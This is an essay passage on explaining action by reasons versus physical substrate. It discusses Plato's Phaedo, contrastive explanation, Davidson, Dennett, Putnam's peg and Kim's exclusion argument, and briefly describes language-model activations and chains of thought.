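# Explaining minds by reasons and by physical substrate

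## What it means to explain by reasons and by substrate

An explanation of what somebody did can cite the person's reasons, the considerations they took to count in favour of doing it. It can also cite the person's *substrate*, the physical or low-level parts and processes (bones, neurons, chemical reactions) in which everything the person does takes place. Substrate explanations also apply to much besides human action. Physicists explain the look of a red patch by light waves and the sound of a melody by vibrating air, and researchers now explain the output of AI systems by the numbers inside them. Philosophers disagree about whether a substrate explanation, if it were complete enough, would explain what reasons explain.

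Plato's *Phaedo* (Fowler's translation, 1914) contains an early and still standard statement of the problem. Socrates, awaiting execution in an Athenian prison, tells his friends that he once eagerly read the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras, who was said to take mind to be the cause of all things. He hoped to learn why it was best for the earth and the stars to be as they are, but found explanations in terms of air, ether and water. He complains that this is like saying that Socrates acts from intelligence, then explaining why he is sitting in prison by how his bones and sinews allow his legs to bend. It is also like explaining the conversation with his friends by voice, air and hearing. He thinks the real causes are that the Athenians judged it best to condemn him and that he judged it best to stay and accept the penalty. Had he judged otherwise, he would have fled to Megara or Boeotia long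 ago, with the same bones and sinews.

Plato's Socrates grants that without bones and sinews he could not have done what he thought right, but he denies that they are the cause of his doing it. He distinguishes the cause from "the thing without which the cause could never be a cause".

The anatomical answer covers how a human body manages to sit at all, and what would go wrong if a sinew tore. A doctor could use it. But it is silent on why this man is still in this building, because, as Wiitala, in *Causes in Plato's Phaedo*, points out, sitting and escaping both need a body with bones, sinews and limbs that bend. The answer by reasons skips the mechanics and supplies the considerations, and these have an order. On Wiitala's reading, Socrates believes that it is more just and noble to undergo whatever penalty the city imposes, and the Athenians have in fact voted against him; from the two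 together it follows, for him, that staying is better. Take away either one and the case for staying collapses. Wiitala also imagines a jailer who ties Socrates to the bench while he struggles to stand. The posture is roughly the same, but "he thought it best to sit" is now false. (The sinews are also straining against the ropes, so the two cases differ physically as well.)

Modern readers can easily read too much into the passage. The Greek word *aitia*, which Fowler translates as "cause", can also mean "explanation" or "reason why", and *Aitios Words and the Metaphysics of Active Causation* (1996), a Cornell dissertation, argues that acts of mind in the *Phaedo* are both reasons and causes. So Socrates is not separating reasons from causes. He also has a strict standard for causes, which Wiitala reconstructs as the rule that the true cause of a thing could not have been responsible for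 its contrary. Socrates' bones are therefore not the cause of his staying in prison, since they would have served just as well for running away. In ordinary usage, which is looser, a drug that makes one patient drowsy and another agitated is a cause of both effects.

A more serious problem is that an explanation based on bones is easy to refute. A present-day substrate explanation would also include the nerve signals and the brain events behind them, which, unlike the bones, would presumably have been different if Socrates had fled. The argument works against an account that leaves out most of the relevant physics, but it is much harder to say whether it works against a complete one.

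### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of science can make Socrates' complaint more exact. Many why-questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, called the *foil*. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to build up food reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes of the famine, but which one explains it depends on the foil. Lipton proposes, roughly, that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

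Explaining Socrates' behavior by his reasons need not compete with explaining it by his body, because the two can answer different questions. His bones and sinews don't explain why he stayed rather than fled, since he would have had the same ones on the road to Megara. They do explain why he is sitting up rather than lying in a heap on the floor, a question to which his views on justice are irrelevant.

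But reasons and the substrate can sometimes explain the same contrasts, so it would be a mistake to assign each its own set. If Socrates had broken his leg on the night of the planned escape, a fact about a bone would explain why he stayed rather than fled. Reasons can also fail to explain a contrast, as his bones did. Lipton borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lewis's wish to go where he had good friends was one cause of his going to Monash, but it does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends at both. The invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford did not invite him.

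Lipton admits that his rule is too simple as it stands. It works smoothly where there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients of whom only one fell ill, and less smoothly where the foil never happened. There was no second Socrates who fled. In such cases one has to ask what would have been different in this very man had he gone, which is the comparison Lipton thinks we really want and can never observe. (With a computer program an experimenter can come a good deal closer, by running it again with one thing changed.)

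People rarely state the foil, so listeners have to guess it. In the stock example, the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and supposedly answered, "Because that's where the money is." This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but his questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people guess the foil. They gave 200 online participants 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose which foil somebody asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. Separate groups judged what they expected to happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58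 for prior expectation. People seem to look back from the event and ask what the questioner might have found surprising. The study used only five basic scenarios and supplied three options for each, so it tested how people choose among foils, not how they come up with them.

A true answer can therefore miss the question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. The heat explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since it was a reason to do either. Some writers discussed in the survey deny that every why-question has a foil, an alternative that the answer must rule out, since someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal chain. That seems right, and so "what in the brain led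 up to this?" is a good question even when nobody has an alternative in mind.

### Kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an action, from *motivating* reasons, for which somebody actually acts, and both from reasons that merely explain. Take a woman who vacuums her house at six in the morning (the example is adapted from the encyclopedia). The floor is dirty and she will have no time later. These facts favour vacuuming now, so they are normative reasons. She knows this, but she vacuums because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, which is her motivating reason. She is also short of sleep, and would have let the grudge go if she had slept better. The lack of sleep helps to explain what she did, as ice might explain why a bridge is closed, but it did not favour vacuuming,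 and she did not act in the light of it.

A reasons explanation, in the sense that matters for the comparison with physics, cites motivating reasons. It can be correct even if those reasons were bad or false. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she has been unfaithful. He acts on her supposed infidelity, but the fact that explains the killing is that he believes in it. The vacuuming case raises a different puzzle, which is what makes it true that the woman acted on one of the two considerations she had in mind and not the other. Donald Davidson answered in 1963 that the reason for which she acts is the one that causes the action.

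### Being physical, and being best explained by physics

A *high-level property* is one that we can describe without mentioning any substrate, such as being a melody, being red, or believing that it is raining. People tend to confuse several ideas about how such properties relate to their substrates.

*Supervenience* is the weakest of these relations. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates it with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco in every microphysical detail. The two canvases cannot differ in shape or weight, so these properties supervene on the microphysics of the canvas. Because the canvases have different painters, being a forgery supervenes on the microphysics only if the history of the canvas is included.

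To *reduce* a high-level property is to go further and show that it is nothing over and above properties of the substrate, or that those properties explain it. *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?* discusses Ernest Nagel's account, in which a reduction explains the behaviour of things in one domain entirely in terms of things in another. *Multiple realisation* means that one high-level property occurs in different substrates, or in different states of the same substrate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

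Hilary Putnam made multiple realisation famous in 1967 as an argument against identifying mental states with brain states. Water is H2O everywhere. If hunger goes with one sort of brain state in a mammal and another in a mollusc, there is no such equation for hunger, and many philosophers concluded that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience. Critics have replied that a reduction does not need a one-to-one match, and that real cases of multiple realisation are rarer than they look. One disputed case involves ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory part of the brain. The animals could see, which seemed to be vision in a new substrate. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Software is a safer example. A "copy" command runs on many kinds of hardware, and no single physical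 process occurs every time.

The same command separates two claims that arguments about minds often merge. One is physicalism, a claim about what exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that everything either is physical or supervenes on the physical. The other claim is that physics gives the best explanation of everything. Each run of "copy" is only an electrical process, yet someone who wants to know why two files now have the same contents learns more from the command's name than from a table of voltages. Physicalism alone does not settle which explanation is best. Supervenience certainly does not, since, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on the subject, a supervenience claim leaves open why the two sets of properties go together. So one can think that Socrates is entirely physical and still think that his view of justice better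 explains why he stayed. A physicalist can also reject that explanation as the better one, but doing so takes a further argument.

### Levels, and language models

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be explained: what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute, what procedure it uses, and what hardware runs that procedure. One of his examples was a cash register. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits shoppers' expectations that buying nothing should cost nothing and that the order of the goods should not affect the total. The procedure might be to add the units column first and carry, and the hardware might be metal wheels or a chip. Marr's top level therefore includes something like a reason, but it is a reason for the design, and the machine need not have any reasons of its own.

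A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a neural network, which is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. An *activation* is a number the network computes along the way. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A *feature* is a pattern or direction among the activations that researchers link to a concept or to a role in the calculation. The *chain of thought* is the working that many models write out before they answer.

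Features, activations and chains of thought do not fit neatly on Marr's levels. A feature belongs to the level of the procedure. Activations look like hardware compared with a belief or an argument, but like software compared with a chip, because different chips can compute the same activations. "Substrate" is therefore a relative term, and for a language model it will usually mean the activations and weights, with the silicon another level down. A chain of thought is output, and although it often reads like a list of motivating reasons, those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

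### Three questions

When people ask whether the substrate explains the mind, they may be asking how something feels, why it happened, or why it made sense. Early in the *Phaedo*, the jailers take off Socrates' chain, and he rubs his leg and remarks on how pleasure follows pain. A physiologist could trace the nerves involved, but some philosophers would say this leaves out why relief feels the way it does, an alleged shortfall called the *explanatory gap*. Why his hand moved to his leg is a causal question. Substrate explanations are strongest there, because one can test them by changing a single factor and seeing whether the outcome changes. Why it made sense for him to stay in prison is a question about the reasons for staying. Unlike physical causes, those reasons can be wise or foolish, and friends can argue with them, as his did.

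Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A complete account of how red looks to us would not give red's reason for looking that way, because red has no reasons. It is unclear whether a language model has any feelings to explain, but we can still ask what produced its answer and whether anything in the model served as a reason for it.

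## Do reasons explain something that causes do not?

In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote that we explain nature but understand the life of the mind, because our evidence for the two differs. A physicist observes separate events and has to hypothesize what connects them, whereas someone who takes a remark as an insult and loses her temper experiences the connection directly and does not need to infer it. Dilthey concluded that history and the other human sciences need their own method.

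English-speaking philosophers later took up the narrower question of whether explaining an action by the agent's reason means naming one of its causes. In the 1950s many said it does not. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that it does, and his argument changed the prevailing opinion. In 2002 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the causal view as dominant.

### The case against causes

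Ludwig Wittgenstein drew the distinction in the *Blue Book*, notes that he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. A teacher points to a sample and says that this colour is called red, and later tells a pupil to paint a red patch. Why did the pupil paint just this colour? He may point to the sample, recall that the teacher called it red, and say that his patch matches it. That is a reason. Or he may say that ever since the lesson this colour has come to mind whenever he hears the word, which is a cause. For Wittgenstein a claim about causes is a hypothesis, which needs a number of observations that agree. The pupil needs no such observations to give his reason, because he is doing something more like showing the calculation that led to a result. (Wittgenstein took a similar view of explanations in aesthetics.)

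Wittgenstein allows that the pupil may have painted automatically and pointed to the sample only afterwards, and he still counts this as giving a reason, by way of justification after the fact. People do talk this way. But there is surely a difference between a pupil who worked from the sample and one who merely cites it, and Wittgenstein has to explain that difference. In a parallel case, he describes a pupil who writes 1, 4, 9, 16 under the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4. The answers accord with the rule of squaring and with any number of other rules. Wittgenstein says the rule of squaring is *involved* only if an expression of it forms part of the pupil's working, for instance because he wrote the formula down and used it. It is hard to explain what "used" means without mentioning causes.

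Later philosophers mostly debated other people's versions of Wittgenstein's view. Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, argues that the writers Wittgenstein influenced overshadowed his own arguments. The most important of them was Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she proposed that intentional actions are those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. A man sawing a plank may not know that it is Smith's. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can reject the question by saying he didn't know he was, although he can still say why he is sawing. And if he knocks over a cup and explains that a face at the window made him jump, he has given a mental cause but not a reason.

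The argument that did most to persuade people in these years was the *logical-connection argument*. A. I. Melden, a prominent defender, held roughly the following:

1. A cause and its effect must be logically distinct.
2. Nobody can say what it is to want to turn on the light without mentioning turning on the light.
3. So the want and the action are not logically distinct.
4. So the want does not cause the action.

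Davidson answered that the second step is about descriptions, while causes and effects are events. If a cigarette caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true almost by logic alone, yet the cigarette and the fire are still two things. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, adds that we can describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, though the pain and the drilling are different things. It is also doubtful that wanting to turn on the light has any tight logical connection with doing so. People can want something without acting on it, and their wants also show in their feelings and other actions. The numbered argument therefore fails, and few philosophers now defend it in this form.

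### Davidson's "because"

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), makes a positive case that reasons are causes. He first describes a reason for acting as a *pro attitude* (a desire, a sense of duty or anything else that favours actions of some kind) paired with a belief that the action is of that kind. Suppose I flip a switch because I want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on, and I also happen to alert a prowler. On Davidson's view, I have done one thing that can be described in several ways, and my reason explains it under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler".

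Having such a pair of want and belief is not enough to explain an action, as the case of the woman vacuuming at six in the morning showed. Davidson's own example is a man who is poisoning Charles. The man wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and he believes the poison will do both. Either want, together with that belief, would make sense of what he does. Suppose he stands to inherit and acts only for the money. His wish to spare Charles pain is real, and he has it in mind as he pours the poison. It would justify the act better than greed does, but it is not why he acts. A list of everything he wants and believes would be the same whether he kills from pity or from greed, and so would an account of how well each consideration supports the killing. Something else must distinguish the reason he acts on from the reason he merely has, and Davidson proposes that the first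 causes the action.

The proposal fits how we would try to find out which motive moved him. If it was greed, he would presumably have put the bottle away on hearing that Charles had changed his will. If it was pity, he would presumably have put it away on hearing that Charles was no longer in pain. Neither result is certain, because the other motive might have taken over once the first had gone. In both cases we ask what would have happened had one factor been different, which is also how people test causal claims.

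Davidson wrote that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for such a scheme is that it alone promises to account for the connection between reasons and actions, though he did not present this as a proof. His opponents had said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a wider pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons reveal such patterns. But the driver might have had a reason to signal and yet raised his arm to wave at a friend. His action would still fit the pattern of rules and road junctions, and the explanation that he was signalling would be false.

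The case of Charles also weakens Wittgenstein's claim that we conjecture causes but not motives. A man with one creditable motive and one shabby one can easily be wrong about which of them moved him. Davidson grants that we usually know our reasons without evidence, and replies that one can know of a causal connection without having collected instances of it. Speaks objects that this shows at most that such knowledge is compatible with reasons being causes. Davidson's account still doesn't explain how people know, without evidence, which of their own states caused their actions. If the causal view is right, people's reports of their own reasons are claims about causes, and psychologists can check them.

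### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson said that a reason must cause the action. He did not say that this was sufficient, and two later examples show why. In the first, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. The man wanted to kill his enemy, believed that shooting would do it, and caused the death by shooting. Yet it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. One can try to exclude this case by requiring events to go roughly as the agent planned, since the man did not plan the stampede.

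That remedy does not help with the other example, where the deviation is inside the agent. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His want and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he did not choose to let go and did not let go intentionally. Adding a further want, to loosen his hold here and now, does not solve the problem, since that want might also loosen his hold by making him tremble. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to explain it as done for a reason.

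Speaks describes two responses, the more modest of which compares action with seeing. If a surgeon's probe made you seem to see a vase, and the surgeon had chosen that experience because there was a vase in the room, the vase would have helped to cause your experience, but you would not be seeing it. Philosophers can say that a vase must cause the experience "in the right way" and leave scientists to find out what that way is. The more ambitious response, which Speaks finds in Davidson and in work by Kieran Setiya, tries to say what the right way is for action. Simple movements count as intentional if the agent's attitudes keep guiding them, and their further results count if they come about according to plan. A climber who lets go on purpose adjusts his fingers as the rope slides and opens them wider if it catches, while the unnerved climber makes no such adjustments.

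Guidance looks like the right idea, but it is itself a causal notion that needs explaining, and one could probably invent a deviant case for it too. Speaks asks whether Davidson's "because" ends up as unexplained as his opponents'. Up to a point it does, since Davidson complained that they could not account for the word, yet his own account relies on the phrase "in the right way", which he could not spell out. But the two examples show only that a reason can cause someone's behavior without the person acting on that reason. Davidson's opponents would need a case of somebody acting on a reason that had no causal influence, and neither example is such a case.

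### Causes without laws of the mind

If reasons are causes, it may seem that psychology must eventually become part of physical science. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, attributes this inference to Scott Sehon, who rejects the conclusion and therefore holds that everyday explanations of action cite purposes instead of causes. Stoutland's own view is that many of them are causal, in a different sense from the explanations of physics. Davidson blocks the inference in another way. His position, *anomalous monism*, rests on three premises that look inconsistent:

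1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Suppose my wanting the light on causes my finger to move. The second premise implies that some strict law covers the two events, and the third implies that this law can't be stated in terms of wanting. It must apply to the events under other descriptions, and Davidson thinks only physics has the vocabulary for strict laws. So my wanting the light on has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. This gives monism, the view that there is only one kind of event. The monism is anomalous, or lawless, because no strict law connects the mental description with the physical one.

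Davidson treats causation as a relation between events, however we describe them, and laws as statements that depend on the description. He imagines a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but we wouldn't look for a law relating events by page number. There is no strict law about hurricanes and catastrophes either, though laws about air, water and timber presumably cover what happened.

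The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Davidson asks what it would take to define, without mental terms, the belief that there is life on Mars. We might say that the believer utters "Yes" when asked "Is there life on Mars?". But that shows belief only if he understands English, heard the question and meant to answer it, and each added condition brings in another mental term. Davidson thinks this will never end, because we ascribe a belief only as part of a whole set of beliefs, wants and intentions. The set has to be reasonably coherent, and we revise any part of it when it stops making sense. Nothing in physics corresponds to this requirement, so he expects no exact match between a belief and a type of brain state. He allows rough correlations, which can be good evidence in particular cases, and he admits that he cannot prove the premise.

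Critics have attacked both Davidson's premises and his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, John McDowell suggested that the demand for a law behind every cause is hard to reconcile with Davidson's own rejection of any sharp division between our concepts and the raw content they organise. A more common objection, which Hornsby mentions, is that the position makes the mind *epiphenomenal*, a by-product with no effects. If the strict law applies to my wanting only as a physical event, the fact that it was a wanting seems irrelevant to what happened. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into his exclusion argument.

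The lack of strict laws does little to set minds apart. Hurricanes have no strict laws of their own either, as Davidson says, and nobody concludes that meteorologists need a special form of understanding. If reasons explain something that other causes do not, it must be because of the demand for good sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, whenever Davidson defends his argument in detail, it is about this demand, and how far we must use our own, perhaps parochial, standards to explain what other people do.

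### What a reason adds to a cause

One of Davidson's examples is a man who boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to get to England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. His desire to reach England and his belief that the plane is going there explain why he boarded. They also show what was sensible about boarding and where he went wrong. If a fellow passenger told him the plane's real destination and he believed it, the same desire would lead him to get off. If he had sleepwalked aboard instead, a doctor might explain the causes fully and correctly, but there would be no mistake for the fellow passenger to correct.

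Davidson says that every reasons explanation justifies the action in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, by showing that from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for it. Other philosophers give justification a much larger role. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is not only to describe it but to place it in the *logical space of reasons*, where people justify what they say and can be asked to. If I say that I know the bank is shut, you may ask how I know, and "I just find myself saying so" is not an adequate answer. McDowell extended the idea from knowledge to thought and action in general. He distinguishes explanations that make a thing intelligible by showing that it is as it rationally ought to be, or nearly so, from those that show it is an instance of how things generally tend to happen.

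McDowell's contrast allows reasons to be causes. A single event can be part of both kinds of explanation, as Davidson also holds. But the contrast does imply that someone could know all the causes of an action, in physical terms, without knowing what counted in favor of it. They would lack knowledge of how one consideration supports another, for instance that wanting to reach England is a reason to board a plane that goes there. Measuring a passenger's brain might establish that he wanted to reach England and believed the plane went there, but it would not establish that these gave him a reason to board.

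Davidson's own account gives grounds for doubting that all reasons explanations add this much. He says that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even at the moment when he gives in. The yen is a pro attitude, and the man believes that what he is drinking is paint, so by Davidson's definition he has a reason, and it causes him to drink. Yet Anscombe would ask him what was good about drinking paint, and it is hard to see what he could answer. His case looks more like a compulsion accompanied by a belief. So a matching want and belief, even when they cause an action, do not always make it intelligible in the way McDowell describes. For that, the agent must also see something in the action that counts in its favour.

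### Beliefs as patterns

Everyone in this dispute has so far assumed that beliefs and wants exist. Daniel Dennett asked what it takes for them to exist. He distinguished three strategies of prediction. From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as we usually do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to a thermostat.

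Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a set of pictures to answer the worry that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. Each picture is a frame of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black. This makes five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls *bar code*. The program then added random noise, more to some frames than to others. In one frame the bars are nearly perfect, in others they show through heavy speckling, and in the last only specks are visible.

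Dennett uses a test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to decide whether the bar pattern is real. A frame has a pattern if it can be described exactly in fewer bits than the 900 needed to send it dot by dot, whether or not anyone has found the shorter description. Otherwise, it is random. The nearly perfect frame can be sent as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ...". Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about ninety. Once around ninety dots are wrong, a plain list of exceptions no longer makes the description shorter. More efficient codes still work with many more errors. With a quarter of the dots wrong, they need about 730 bits for the exceptions. Once each dot has an even chance of being wrong, no code can be expected to shorten the description, and the frame no longer has the bar pattern.

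People often don't want an exact copy and may accept a description like "bar code, a quarter of it noise" despite its errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and allows for many mistakes. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate more. Both gamblers get rich by betting on the patterns they use, so both patterns are real.

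Dennett thinks beliefs and wants are patterns that let us predict behaviour with far less calculation than physics would require. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that she will duck, because she will see it coming and does not want to be hit. Predicting this by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and every signal from her eye to her muscles would be hopeless. To show that this shortcut does not depend on gaps in the physics, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule about their neighbours. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but only by calculating trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognises the chess player can instead work out White's best move, and will be right much of the time. Dennett also counts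 such patterns as causes. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws bigger crowds in New York than in Tokyo, and to predict the difference one needs to know who can read it, not what typeface it is in. Dennett's notion of cause is looser than Davidson's because it does not require a strict law.

As Dennett presents him, Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they are also structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought, with the untidiness of behaviour added on top as the noise was added to the bars. Dennett replies that a clear pattern need not have a clear source. In another set of frames, he started with dots clustered loosely around five positions, then repeatedly applied a crude sharpening rule that gives all three dots in a small window the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly firm edges appeared, although the program contained no instruction to draw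 bars. Dennett quotes Anscombe making a similar point about reasoning. She says it would generally be absurd to take the steps of a practical argument as a record of mental processes, but that they describe "an order which is there" whenever people act with intentions. Dennett's reply shows that Fodor's inner sentences are not needed to explain the pattern. He accepts that this does not rule them out, and what is in the brain is a question for experiment.

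Richard Rorty held, as Dennett reports it, that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and that the success of talk about beliefs may be something its users encourage one another to see. Dennett compares astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He says nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. That seems a fair answer to Rorty, because predictions about who will duck, or who will turn up at noon, are right far too often for mutual encouragement to explain.

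Dennett's harder disagreement is with Davidson, whose argument assumed that there was a fact about which reason the poisoner acted on. Dennett describes two people who interpret the same woman, Ella, and whose predictions are equally good over the long run but differ on crucial occasions. One predicts that she will kill herself and the other does not. Dennett thinks that even if she does, nothing may make the first account of her beliefs the true one, because the second had as many successes elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if "he did it from pity" and "he did it for the money" predicted the poisoner's behaviour equally well, there might be no fact about which was his reason.

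Such ties are probably rare. Both accounts of the poisoner fit what he did that evening, but they differ on what he would have done if Charles had changed his will. Dennett himself accepts changing one factor as a test of what causes what. Nobody can rerun that evening, so evidence about people usually comes from what they do on other occasions.

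## Is a lower-level explanation always better?

Hilary Putnam, who made multiple realisation famous, used the example of a wooden peg to argue that a more fundamental explanation is not always better. Many people expect that a complete description of every particle in Socrates' body, if anyone could produce it, would explain why he stayed in prison better than his views on justice do. Bones and sinews explain little about his staying, but the complete description would leave out nothing physical. Physics also covers everything that happens and has strict laws, whereas psychology covers only a small part of the world and its generalisations have exceptions.

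### Putnam's peg

Putnam's "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) describes a board with two holes, a square one an inch wide and a round one an inch across. A square peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, passes through the square hole but not the round one. This is because the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is narrower than the square hole but too wide, from corner to corner, for the round one. By Pythagoras' theorem, its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches.

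Putnam allows that a physicist might be able to describe the peg and board as two enormous clusters of particles, work out every path the clusters could take, and derive that none of them takes the peg through the round hole. He denies that this would be a good explanation, if it is one at all. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism*, a note that disputes some of Putnam's arguments, quotes his reason: from the fact that we can deduce a system's behaviour from a description of its particles, "it does not follow that it can be explained from that description".

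The derivation gives the position of every particle but treats all the positions alike. If the grain of the wood had been different, thousands of lines of the calculation would change, but the peg would still stick. If a carpenter planed the peg down to 0.7 inches, its diagonal would be 0.99 inches and it would go through the round hole. The geometry shows that every rigid square peg between about 0.71 and 1 inch wide will pass through the square hole and stick at the round one, whether it is oak or steel. Someone who had only the derivation for this peg could learn this by repeating the calculation for thousands of other pegs and sorting the results by width, but she would then have rediscovered the geometrical explanation.

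Putnam accepts that the particles explain why the peg is rigid, and its rigidity helps to explain why it sticks. But he argues that the particles need not explain why it sticks. Explanation does not always carry over from one link of a chain to the next, because the earlier links can bring in a lot of detail that is irrelevant to the final result.

In "The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism" (1999), Elliott Sober objected that the particle account is still an explanation. It gives more detail about one peg, while the geometry covers more pegs, and he thinks no objective rule makes breadth better than detail. Someone who wants to know everything about this peg has no reason to prefer the geometry. This seems right, and it weakens Putnam's conclusion. But it doesn't support the view that lower-level explanations are always better, because that would require a rule favouring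 detail.

A more serious limitation is that width and rigidity are themselves physical properties, so the example compares a coarse physical explanation with a fine one. Putnam wanted it to support the independence of psychology (he wrote that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter), but that requires a further argument that wanting and believing are like width in the relevant way.

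The meaning of "lower" is also less clear than it looks. In 1958 Putnam himself, with Paul Oppenheim, sorted the world into six layers, from societies down to elementary particles. Each layer had its own science, and they hoped to explain each by the ones beneath it. Craver argues in *Levels* that the sciences cannot be ordered this way. Astrophysicists study far larger things than economists do, yet nobody would place astrophysics above economics. Neuroscientists study ions, cells, brain regions and the behaviour of whole animals, and a single theory of how animals remember places draws on all of these. Craver keeps a more modest notion of levels, in which a part of a mechanism is at a lower level than the mechanism. Going lower then means looking at the parts of a particular thing, and the sciences need not form a single hierarchy with physics at the bottom.

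### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's argument, which he developed in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and elsewhere, is about causes, so it does not depend on which explanation people find more useful. Suppose Ann wants the light on and her finger moves to the switch. Her desire supervenes on the state of her brain. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Wanting the light on is not identical with any physical property.
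2. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. So the movement of Ann's finger has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the state of her brain.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless it is a case of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets reach a man's heart together.
5. Ordinary actions are not cases of overdetermination.
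6. So Ann's wanting the light on does not cause her finger to move.

Kim argues that the same problem arises if we say her wanting causes another mental event, such as a decision to get up. The decision also depends on a brain state, so the want could cause the decision only by causing that brain state, which is a physical event that already has a sufficient physical cause.

If Davidson was right that a reason explains an action by causing it, the conclusion would mean that nobody's reasons explain anything they do. Kim rejected this and took the argument to show that we should give up the claim that wanting is distinct from everything physical. He proposed that we define a want by its typical causes and effects, then find out which physical state plays that role in humans, or in octopuses. A human want is then just the human brain state that plays the role, and it has all of that state's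 effects. He thought this would work for beliefs and wants but not for the way experiences feel.

Other philosophers have objected that the argument proves too much. Ned Block asked whether it would also make the causal powers of minds drain into neurons, those of neurons into molecules, and so on down to the bottom level of physics, if there is one. Kim replied that a whole does not compete with its parts to be the cause of something. A ten-kilogram table can break your foot, which none of its molecules could do. In his view, the competition is between two properties of one thing, such as Ann's wanting and the brain state that realises it. This reply preserves the causal power of the table's weight, but it does not obviously preserve that of a property like being a heart, which very different pumps could share. Yet few people would give up the claim that an animal's blood circulates because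 it has a heart.

### Replacing beliefs and wants

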